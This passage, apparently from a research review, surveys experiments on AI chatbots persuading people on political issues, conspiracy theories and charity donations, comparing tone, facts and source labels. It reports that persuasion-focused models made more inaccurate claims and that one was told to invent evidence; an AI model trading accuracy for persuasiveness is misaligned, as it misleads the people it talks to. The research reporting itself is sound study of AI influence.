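A later experiment with a newer model found less benefit from a gentle manner. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans, of whom 469 argued with GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers asked participants to imagine an outspoken acquaintance airing a political opinion at a party, and to argue the other side. Some defended their own view, while others had to argue against their own view as the bot defended it.

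The adversarial bot began with phrases like "No offense, but…" and kept trying to win. The collaborative bot began with "Help me see what I'm missing…" and looked for common ground, though it did not have to concede. Conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes.

Like Hruschka and Appel's participants, people who defended their own view faced a machine that argued against something they believed. The bot's style made no significant difference to their affective polarisation, which the researchers measured as the gap between people's ratings of their own side and of the other side. The gap shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after an adversarial debate and 0.27 after a collaborative discussion. The researchers had expected the debate to backfire, but it did not. These participants also moved towards the other side's position, by d = 0.43 more than people who wrote an essay defending their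 view, and did so under both styles.

The collaborative style did help the devil's advocates. Their affective polarisation fell further after a discussion than after a debate (d = 0.26), and they reported more empathy and more support for democratic norms. But the bot was arguing for what these participants really believed. A receptive manner in that setting makes it easier to argue an opponent's case, which is useful in a classroom but different from being persuaded by a receptive opponent. The researchers also tested many outcomes without correcting for this, so a p-value of 0.021 is not strong evidence.

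Bluntness did no harm when people defended their own view, probably because the two adversarial bots were not equally unpleasant. Zhu and colleagues' bot ended every conversation, even a debate, by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, and the party scene led people to expect vigorous disagreement. Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive bot did nothing similar to soften its disagreement. If the damage comes from contempt or from never being acknowledged, vigorous disagreement may be harmless as long as the bot also gives the person's arguments a little credit.

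The sample may also have been too small. If the groups were equal, about 117 people defended their own view in each style. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37, so it could have missed an advantage of 0.31. But the observed difference slightly favored the adversarial bot, so sample size alone does not explain the result.

People's opinions on the issue shifted and their affective polarisation fell, but the first change seems to have contributed little to the second. Defending one's own view reduced affective polarisation more than playing devil's advocate did, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes in opinion account for only 15% of that advantage.

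### Questions in place of arguments

A bot can go further than softening its arguments and give none at all, as in motivational interviewing, a counselling technique. The interviewer asks what a person thinks and follows up on the answers, looking for experiences or beliefs that conflict with the person's stated position. Someone who wants less immigration might recall that an immigrant nurse cared for their mother. The idea is that people resist a challenge from outside but may accept one they have come up with themselves. This resembles the good listening that was supposed to let speakers discover their own doubts, except that the interviewer is guiding the person towards a particular conclusion.

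Lisa Argyle, who led the study of writing assistance in gun-control chats, later tested the technique with some of the same colleagues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4 try to move Americans away from their existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or politics in school classrooms (1,819). Some participants read a single persuasive message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either gave arguments or conducted a motivational interview. The researchers predicted that the interview would work best.

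The interview often worked worst. Its effects were the least consistent, and on immigration it produced no significant change. The other approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, and none of them clearly beat the generic message.

The listening experiments left open the possibility that, when canvassers listened well, people on both sides moved towards the middle and cancelled each other out in the average. That cannot explain the weak result here, because the model tried to move each person with a clear opinion away from that opinion, and the researchers counted movement in that direction as a success. If questions alone had moderated people on both sides, the interview would have scored well.

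Other features of the experiment may have made the interview less effective. Six typed turns leave little time for a technique that relies on reflection. People who see a counsellor also tend to have mixed feelings about what they want to change, while a survey participant may be content with their view on the border. But the simplest explanation is that people need something new to think about. In *Just the facts*, which tested eight versions of a chatbot that disputes conspiracy theories, only the version that had to persuade without counterevidence failed.

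The interview did better at increasing respect for opponents. In the experiment on classrooms, both kinds of conversation made people more willing to see those who disagreed as reasonable and worthy of respect, but neither single message did. On immigration, no conversation or message had this effect. Argyle and colleagues suspect that the topic explains the difference, since tolerance of diversity was one of the model's main arguments about schools. If so, part of the gain came from the argument for tolerance rather than from conversation itself.

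Questions may still moderate people's views if answering them requires more effort. In Socratic dialogue, a questioner gets people to examine the assumptions and reasons behind their beliefs. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants, describes a chatbot that asked people to spell out supporting arguments. Extreme positions on a gun regulation based on mental health moderated more after these questions than after reflective writing or after help from an AI with emotions or grammar. The comparison with writing suggests that the questions had an effect beyond that of putting one's thoughts on paper. But this result covers only one policy, a fairly unusual one that doesn't fit the usual divide over guns.

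Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, used Socratic questions to teach intellectual humility. In an experiment with 400 people, a model explained the concept, had participants apply it to example situations, and then asked them to invent situations from their own lives where it would help. The control group had an unrelated conversation of similar length. Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the group taught humility and by 0.07 in the control group, a difference of g = 0.46 (g is a version of d corrected for small samples). Improvement was too large to be measurement error for 14.5% of the group taught humility and 4.5% of the control group.

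This result is striking because most earlier attempts to raise general humility had failed or their effects had faded. Its obvious weakness is that the researchers asked participants how humble they were just after they had spent a whole conversation learning that humility is good. Some may have become humbler, while others may only have learned which answer a humble person gives. The study also measured a general disposition, not views on any political issue, so it isn't evidence that Socratic questioning changes political opinions.

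### Taking a single reply apart

"Receptive" and "collaborative" each describe several habits at once. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, the British and American experiment from the summer of 2023, tests a similar set of habits separately. Participants named the political issue that mattered most to them and gave their position. GPT-4 then wrote a single counterargument in the style of a social media reply. The researchers independently varied whether it relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and which party its author supported, if any.

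Respect and evidence made readers report being more open to other views, but none of the four features changed their position on the issue or how certain they were of it. The features also didn't affect how many people clicked a link to learn more. About half of the participants clicked it in every condition.

The offer of compromise had no effect on openness, but it made people less disrespectful in their replies and more willing to compromise. It also made the writer seem better informed, even though it added no information. A disrespectful tone had the reverse effect and made the same kind of argument seem weaker. A reply with evidence, respect, an offer of compromise and no party label about doubled the chance of a high-quality answer, from 24% to 47%.

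These results fit poorly with the theory that receptiveness persuades by improving the speaker's reputation. Readers thought better of the respectful writer and the writer's arguments but did not change their own positions. More than 3,200 people answered the questions about their positions, enough for a sizeable effect to have shown up. One reply may be too little to shift someone on the issue they care about most, but Hruschka and Appel's longer chats did shift people on their most extreme issue, and tone made no difference there either.

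Respect also had no effect on affective polarisation, which appears to conflict with Hruschka and Appel. However, this experiment measured feelings about the main political parties, while Hruschka and Appel measured feelings about a person who disagrees on a particular issue. Courtesy could plausibly improve feelings about such a person without changing feelings about the parties.

### A bot with a party

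All these bots were civil or rude opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) kept the tone civil throughout. They randomly assigned 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to talk to GPT-4.1 playing a member of their own party or the other one. Separately, they randomised whether the bot agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had picked.

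An agreeing bot from the other party reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points compared with an agreeing bot from the participant's own party. The average gap between people's warmth towards the two parties had started at 47.5 points. The bot from the other party also made the parties' positions seem closer together. This fits the idea that emphasising agreement, the "E" in H.E.A.R., helps because opponents overestimate how much they differ. The bot agreed completely, and its manner was no gentler than the other bots'. Some of the goodwill that receptive language earns may likewise come from learning that the other side disagrees less than expected.

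A disagreeing bot from the participant's own party also reduced affective polarisation, by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people cooler towards their own party. Few people would call this reconciliation, which is a good reason to look at feelings towards each party separately.

Participants' own positions did not become more or less extreme in any condition. This is a little surprising, since half of the bots disagreed with them for up to four exchanges, and disagreement was enough to soften people's views in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. The party labels might explain this. Earlier research reviewed by Argyle and colleagues finds that political information usually persuades people a little, but only if they have no strong cue about which group it comes from.

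After talking to an agreeing bot from the other party, people felt warmer towards that party but were less willing to have further political discussions than people in the baseline group, by 0.63 points on a five-point scale. They were also less satisfied with the chat. The listening bot, by contrast, had increased both warmth and willingness to talk.

### What lasted

The following table sets the main experiments side by side. Numbers are effect sizes unless they are described as points.

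| Study | What varied | Effect on attitudes | Effect on feelings about opponents | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hruschka and Appel | Unreceptive, receptive or listening bot, all arguing against the participant | Less extreme than control: 0.27 (listening), 0.28 (unreceptive) | Listening bot ahead of unreceptive bot by 0.31 and 0.55 | Measured only straight after the chat |
| Zhu and colleagues | Adversarial or collaborative bot; defending or attacking one's own view | Softened under both styles when people defended their own view | Style mattered only when people attacked their own view (0.26) | Gap between the sides had reopened two weeks later, on a new topic |
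| Argyle and colleagues | Single message, argument or motivational interview | 2.5 to 4 points; interview often weakest | Respect rose only in the conversations about schools | Measured only straight after |
| *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* | Evidence, respect, compromise and party label in one reply | None | None from evidence, respect or compromise | Measured only straight after |
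| Kim and colleagues | Bot's party; agreement or disagreement | None | Gap in warmth between parties fell by 3 to 5 points | Nearly all gone after at least four weeks |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Socratic dialogue about humility or unrelated chat | Not tested | Not tested; own humility rose by 0.46 | 0.41 after 14 days |

Only half of these studies followed up with participants, and in those that did, better feelings about opponents did not last. Kim and colleagues surveyed 82% of their participants again after at least four weeks. By then the groups no longer differed in warmth towards either party. People whose own party's bot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party, but this was the only effect that remained.

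The result from Zhu and colleagues is less conclusive than it looks in the table. After two weeks, the researchers asked returning participants about people on either side of a new issue. Someone might have kept a kinder view of opponents on postal voting without extending it to opponents on the war in Ukraine. A third of the participants also did not return.

Changes of opinion seem to last longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports much larger experiments in Britain, in which between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for free trade and legal kidney markets using moral principles, appeals to consequences, emotion or stories. All four kinds of argument shifted attitudes, and most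 of the shifts were still present after a week. People may remember an argument and use it again, while the good feeling from a pleasant exchange fades. No single experiment has compared the two, so this is a guess from studies with different topics and conversation partners.

If it is right, it is bad news for receptive chatbots, whose distinctive effect is on feelings. Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements straight after the chat, so we don't know whether the extra goodwill the listening bot produced lasted the week. Kim and colleagues think that repeated conversations may be necessary for a lasting effect. Zhu and colleagues held a second conversation with the 350 people who returned. Those who defended their own views had become slightly more empathetic by the end of the first conversation, but the second did not increase their empathy further.

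## Tone against information in large studies of AI persuasion

Changing a chatbot's manner made little difference to people's attitudes in experiments, but most of those experiments were too small to detect a difference of a point or two on a 100-point scale. In much larger studies of what makes chatbots persuasive, chatbots told to supply facts changed attitudes more than chatbots told to build rapport, which suggests that people respond mainly to information. But nearly all of the chatbots were probably polite whatever their instructions, so these studies are better evidence about information than about tone.

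### Rapport as an instruction

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once because they joined more than one experiment. In total, 42,357 different people took part.

Participants rated one of 707 political proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to win their support for it, and then rated it again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

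The model received one of eight instructions at random. The table gives each instruction's persuasive effect relative to the basic instruction, in points. It also gives the average number of factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect relative to basic | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
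| Mixed | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about real people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the proposal to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
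| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and reflect the answers back before giving evidence | −1.53 | 2.4 |

With the basic instruction, the models moved people 8.3 points towards the proposal, and the information instruction raised this to 10.6. The deep canvassing instruction came closest to a receptive manner. It told the model to ask open-ended questions, use phrases like "What I hear you saying is", and validate the person's emotions. It was the least persuasive of the eight instructions, though it still moved people by about 6.8 points. It trailed the basic instruction by 3.5 points in the third experiment, which used only leading commercial models, but by a non-significant 0.7 points in the second.

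This does not mean that listening makes a chatbot less persuasive. The instruction also told the model to hold back its evidence until it understood the person's view, which leaves less time for argument in a nine-minute chat. Comparing it with the information instruction therefore mixes several differences:

deep canvassing − information = more listening + fewer facts + a later start

It's possible that listening increased persuasion a little and the missing facts reduced it by more. The canvassers' conversations about in-state tuition better isolated the effect of listening, and good listening didn't add to persuasion there either.

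The models may also have been poor at building rapport. According to GPT-4o's grades of 1,000 of the conversations, the models mostly used the strategy they had been given, but no human checked those grades. The researchers stress that their results apply to these strategies as language models carry them out, and people may find a machine's empathy less convincing than a canvasser's.

The British experiments are also relevant to the idea that listening helps a persuader work out what to say. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model information about the participant in advance, including their initial rating and, in many cases, their written reasons for it. This personalisation made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. That difference may understate the value of knowing someone's reasons, because models without this information could still learn the reasons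 during the chat.

### Counting the claims

The researchers attribute the ranking to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. To measure it, they had GPT-4o extract all such claims from the models' messages, a total of 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also counted and rated the claims in a sample of 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their average accuracy scores at 0.84.

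Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The correlation is very uncertain because there were only eight instructions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims, so it does not depend on how GPT-4o counts claims.

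The researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims, and the number of claims does not fully explain how persuasive each instruction was. In the third experiment, the norms instruction produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic one but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Statistics about how many people support a proposal are easy to check but give little reason to think it is a good idea, so the kind of information probably matters as well as the amount.

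Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the advantage was 52%. Rapport might explain some of this advantage, but a conversation also has room for more facts and lets the model answer objections. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message, but they had far fewer participants and could have missed a difference of this size.

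### The cost in accuracy

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate (a score above 50). Accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were instructed to focus on information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% under the information instruction. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

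Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a participant most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

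The models' persuasiveness did not seem to come from falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever that would help, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing so many claims. However, the instruction to deceive lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

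### Against debaters and canvassers

If chatbots persuade by supplying information, they should have an advantage over people, who cannot recall and type facts nearly as fast. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the political topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

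AI models using the information strategy beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive than before and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

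The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made its messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). In this condition, its messages averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds to arrive, whereas it normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restriction also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

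Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it delivers. Participants' ratings partly support this. When the AI had to write like a human, scores for its arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, but scores for feeling understood also fell, by 7 points. A short message leaves less room for both facts and acknowledgement, so the restriction did not isolate the effect of information.

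Other analyses strengthen the case for information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no significant advantage over people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did. These are correlations, however, and a persuader who makes many claims may differ from others in knowledge or skill.

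In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to listening when a partner seemed hard to persuade.

The AI also hedged less than the human persuaders, and adjusting for hedges and emphatic words did not reduce its advantage. So its advantage did not come from hedging, but a version that hedged more might have been more or less persuasive.

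The advantage extended to real donations. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise money for the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. It raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised it by 7.

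Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so it had an advantage in rapport as well as information. They rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including some it had no instructions to use, such as securing small commitments before larger ones. People who had just decided to donate may have thought well of everything about the conversation, in which case the empathy ratings may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

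Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

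Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees the importance of evidence as good news, because it means chatbots change minds by ordinary argument rather than psychological tricks. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy. That may happen over time, but Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of it within a conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

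### Conspiracy theories and stolen elections

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) challenges an influential view that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and protect people's identities. On that view, conspiracy beliefs should be hard to change with information, and facts alone should have almost no effect.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), the conversations averaged less than eight and a half minutes, and more than a quarter of the participants became uncertain of their theory.

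The chatbot was friendly as well as informative, so follow-up experiments removed one feature at a time. In *Just the facts*, only the version without counterevidence failed. The chatbot still worked when people knew it was meant to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when its answers were concise, and when it gave information without using other persuasive techniques.

The success of concise answers can be consistent with the idea that volume is what matters. The experiment divided 1,297 people among eight versions, or roughly 160 each if the groups were equal, so it could show that each version worked but not that they all worked equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI also remained persuasive, just less so. And one precise answer to someone's main piece of evidence may do more to undermine a conspiracy theory than it would to change a view on tax, which rests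 on values as well as facts.

David Rand, one of the researchers, described a more direct test of rapport to Nieman Lab. The original chatbot was very polite and did a lot to build rapport, so the team told it to present only the facts. It worked just as well, and Rand concluded, "I think the politeness isn't key." This is the best evidence from these studies that a warm manner is unnecessary. But a chatbot that only presents facts is neutral rather than rude, and people may react differently to contempt. The result also concerns false beliefs about events, which evidence can do more to settle than arguments over policy.

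Appeals to values do not seem to weaken persuasion when they accompany facts. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two chatbots on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. One tailored its arguments to people's information and the other to their values. Both reduced confidence in the claims more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claims were wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

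In the British experiments, by contrast, the instruction to appeal to people's values made the models less persuasive. The results probably differ because both election chatbots also fact-checked the claims. The British models made only about two factual claims per conversation when they used moral reframing, so appeals to values had largely replaced facts. The election experiments apparently had no version with facts and no tailoring, so it is harder to tell whether appeals to values add anything to the facts.

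### What a constant tone conceals

The strongest apparent evidence for politeness comes from studies of elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada, people whose chatbot supported Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose chatbot supported Pierre Poilievre. The differences were 6 to 10 points in Poland but only 2 to 3 in the United States.

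Stafford points out that politeness and civility, along with evidence, were among the strategies the American chatbots used most. This is unsurprising, because their instructions asked for a respectful case based on argument. It also doesn't show that politeness changed votes, since a chatbot can use a strategy in every conversation without it having any effect.

Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the ordinary chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre by 7.2 points, but the version without facts raised it by only 2.5. Removing facts made no significant difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate. However, someone can warm to a candidate without deciding to vote for them, so voting intentions could easily fail to reflect a loss of persuasion.

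The remaining 2.5 points may not be due to politeness, because a chatbot can give reasons without citing evidence, and those reasons may have persuaded people. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

A simple model shows why these comparisons cannot settle the matter. Let T be 1 if a chatbot is courteous and 0 if its tone is neutral, and let F be 1 if it supplies facts and 0 if it does not:

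attitude change = a + bT + cF + dTF

Here b is the effect of courtesy without facts, c is the effect of facts without courtesy, and d is any extra effect of combining them. If every chatbot is courteous, T is always 1. The version with facts produces a + b + c + d, and the version without them produces a + b. The difference is c + d, the effect of facts from a courteous chatbot. Because b cancels out, it could be large, zero or negative without changing the result. Facts might also work only when the chatbot is courteous, in which case the whole difference would be d.

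If a control group has an equally pleasant chat about something else, comparing it with people who talked to a courteous persuader removes the effect of any general improvement in mood. But the comparison cannot show whether courtesy makes people more willing to accept an argument, because the control chat contains no argument.

An experiment could separate these effects by randomising tone and facts independently, giving four groups: courteous with facts, neutral with facts, courteous without facts, and neutral without facts. The two versions with facts would need to make the same claims at the same speed and in messages of similar length. A model could write the arguments first and then add or remove hedges and acknowledgements. A fifth group with a dismissive chatbot would show whether rudeness does more harm than courtesy does good. Researchers should also measure feelings about opponents,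 which courtesy may improve even if it doesn't change attitudes.

The experiment would have to be large but feasible. If answers varied as much as they did in the third British experiment, about 1,900 people in each of the four main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point average effect of courtesy. Detecting whether courtesy makes facts one point more persuasive would take four times as many people, about 31,000 in total.

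## Whether it matters that the partner is a machine

When a person says "I see your point, and I may be wrong about this", the listener can take it as a sign that a good argument might change the speaker's mind. The same words from a chatbot are harder to interpret, because many people doubt that software has opinions to change. If receptive language works only as evidence of an open mind, it should stop working once people know that their partner is a machine. Researchers have tested part of this by keeping the text the same and changing only who participants think wrote it. Their results conflict. An AI label made people more open to an opposing view in some experiments, made no difference in another, and clearly weakened persuasion in conversations about COVID-19.

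### Social actors with nothing to lose

According to one long-standing account, people treat computers as social actors. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) cites decades of research, much of it by Clifford Nass and colleagues, in which people responded to computers socially and sometimes applied social norms to them. People can do this without believing that the machine has a mind. If the account is right, a receptive chatbot should affect people much as a receptive person does. Hruschka and Appel started from this idea, and their participants reciprocated the receptiveness of a bot they knew was software, as people do with each other.

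However, people may respond less socially to a machine, which could make it more persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. People may feel less need to defend their freedom of opinion against a machine. They may also worry less about losing face, since admitting a mistake to a computer doesn't harm their reputation. And they may apply the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut of assuming that a machine has typical machine qualities, such as neutrality.

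All three would make receptive language less useful to a chatbot. If hedges and acknowledgements persuade by making a conversation less threatening, they can have little effect in one that was hardly threatening to begin with.

### Why argue with something that can't be persuaded?

A different account is based on the belief that a chatbot has no real opinion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to move participants away from their initial positions.

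Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said that an AI cannot genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they make less effort when they think the other side cannot change. Arguing also strengthens people's own views by making them think of more reasons for them, so people who don't argue miss that reinforcement.

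Three variations support this explanation. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, and also when they gave people the explicit goal of persuading their partner. People argued more in both cases. The AI lost its advantage when participants read a message that they could not answer. If people simply trusted machines more, the advantage should have remained. Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Also, a preference for morning exercise is presumably easier to give up than a view on abortion.

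The participants' wording also makes receptiveness harder to measure. People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed explicitly less often and used fewer negations and reasoning statements. Yeomans and colleagues' software gives all three a negative weight, so these people would probably score as more receptive. Yet if Tomaino is right, they wrote that way because they saw no point in arguing. A high score in a conversation with a chatbot may therefore reflect indifference to the partner as well as openness to its view.

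### It depends on the human

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found an advantage for AI without any conversation. The paper reports four preregistered studies with 2,116 people. Everyone in a given study read the same message against their own view, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a human source.

In the first study, on universal healthcare, readers rated ChatGPT as less biased than another participant (4.14 vs. 4.64), more informative (6.16 vs. 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 vs. 5.59). When the second study replaced the participant with an expert, ChatGPT still seemed less biased and more informative, and the gap in perceived intent to persuade widened (5.26 vs. 6.54). In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala suggests that people assume a human opponent is uninformed,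 biased and trying to win.

The other two studies measured how receptive readers felt towards the opposing position. Readers felt more receptive to a message about vaccination from Bard, a Google chatbot, than to the same message from a social media influencer. They also felt more receptive to a message about gun control from another Google model than to one from an advocacy group, and the model's message left them slightly warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

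These comparisons favour the machine, because influencers and advocacy groups exist partly to persuade. There was no group that read no message, so the 4.5-point difference in warmth could also mean that the advocacy group put readers off. Lu and colleagues mention preliminary evidence of attitude change, but the results they set out concern perceptions, openness and feelings. These results are compatible with Tomaino's finding that AI had no persuasive advantage in a one-way message, since readers may be more willing to hear a machine out without being more convinced by it.

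Conversations about conspiracy theories give less reason to think that an AI label helps. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and separately varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

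Among participants whose partner was labeled an "expert", 45% later used language showing that they thought the partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ between those who thought they had talked to a human and those who suspected an AI. Participants' use of argument connectives also did not differ significantly between the labels, which does not support the idea that people argue less with a machine.

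Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the data. It favoured a model without label or tone by about 518,000 to 1. The rejected model had six extra terms, including interactions, so the evidence is equivalent to odds of roughly 9 to 1 against each term (9 to the sixth power is about 531,000). That is good evidence against a sizeable label effect, but much weaker than odds of 518,000 to 1.

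An expert's authority might also have offset any advantage from the AI label. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment on false political beliefs that attributed ChatGPT's side of a conversation to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The expert label increased belief change, while the ChatGPT label did not.

Ballot and colleagues expected an AI label to help counter COVID-19 conspiracy theories but found the opposite. Their 554 participants, all with negative attitudes to the vaccine, either debated with Claude Sonnet 4 or had an unrelated chat about the fire service. Some of the debaters believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A second copy of the model rewrote the messages in a human-like tone under both labels to keep the style consistent.

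Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points when the partner was labeled an AI and by about 12.9 when it was labeled a human. People also found the supposed AI less neutral (d = 0.52) and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Tomaino's account would predict less counterarguing with an AI, but people did not report less.

The human label had one advantage that it may not have deserved. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting. About 182 people were left in that group. Even if none of the 87 had changed their beliefs at all, the average fall would have been:

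(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 ≈ 8.7 points

The human label would still have come out ahead, but by less than 2 points instead of nearly 6. The rewritten messages were also less polite than usual, and an occasional spelling mistake may seem natural from a student but odd from an AI.

| Study | Supposed human source | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Another participant | Conversation | AI label more persuasive |
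| Lu and colleagues | Participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group | One message | AI seemed less biased; readers more receptive where measured |
| Boissin and colleagues | Expert | Two rounds | No significant difference |
| Goel | Expert or layperson | Five rounds or five minutes | Only the expert label increased belief change |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Three rounds | Human label more persuasive |

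The studies probably disagree partly because they compared the machine with different human sources. A machine may seem impartial compared with a gun lobby, but not compared with a student who has nothing to gain. This cannot be the whole explanation, because readers in Lu and colleagues' study also thought ChatGPT was less biased than another participant. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots over time, and that the health topic made them warier still.

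Both studies link perceived neutrality to openness, but they differ on which source people find more neutral. In Ballot and colleagues' mediation analysis, neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between the two labels. As elsewhere, the mediator was not randomised, and people may call a partner neutral because it has just convinced them. If neutrality does matter, an AI label helps where people expect a person to be more partisan than a machine and hurts where they expect the reverse.

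### Real people as partners

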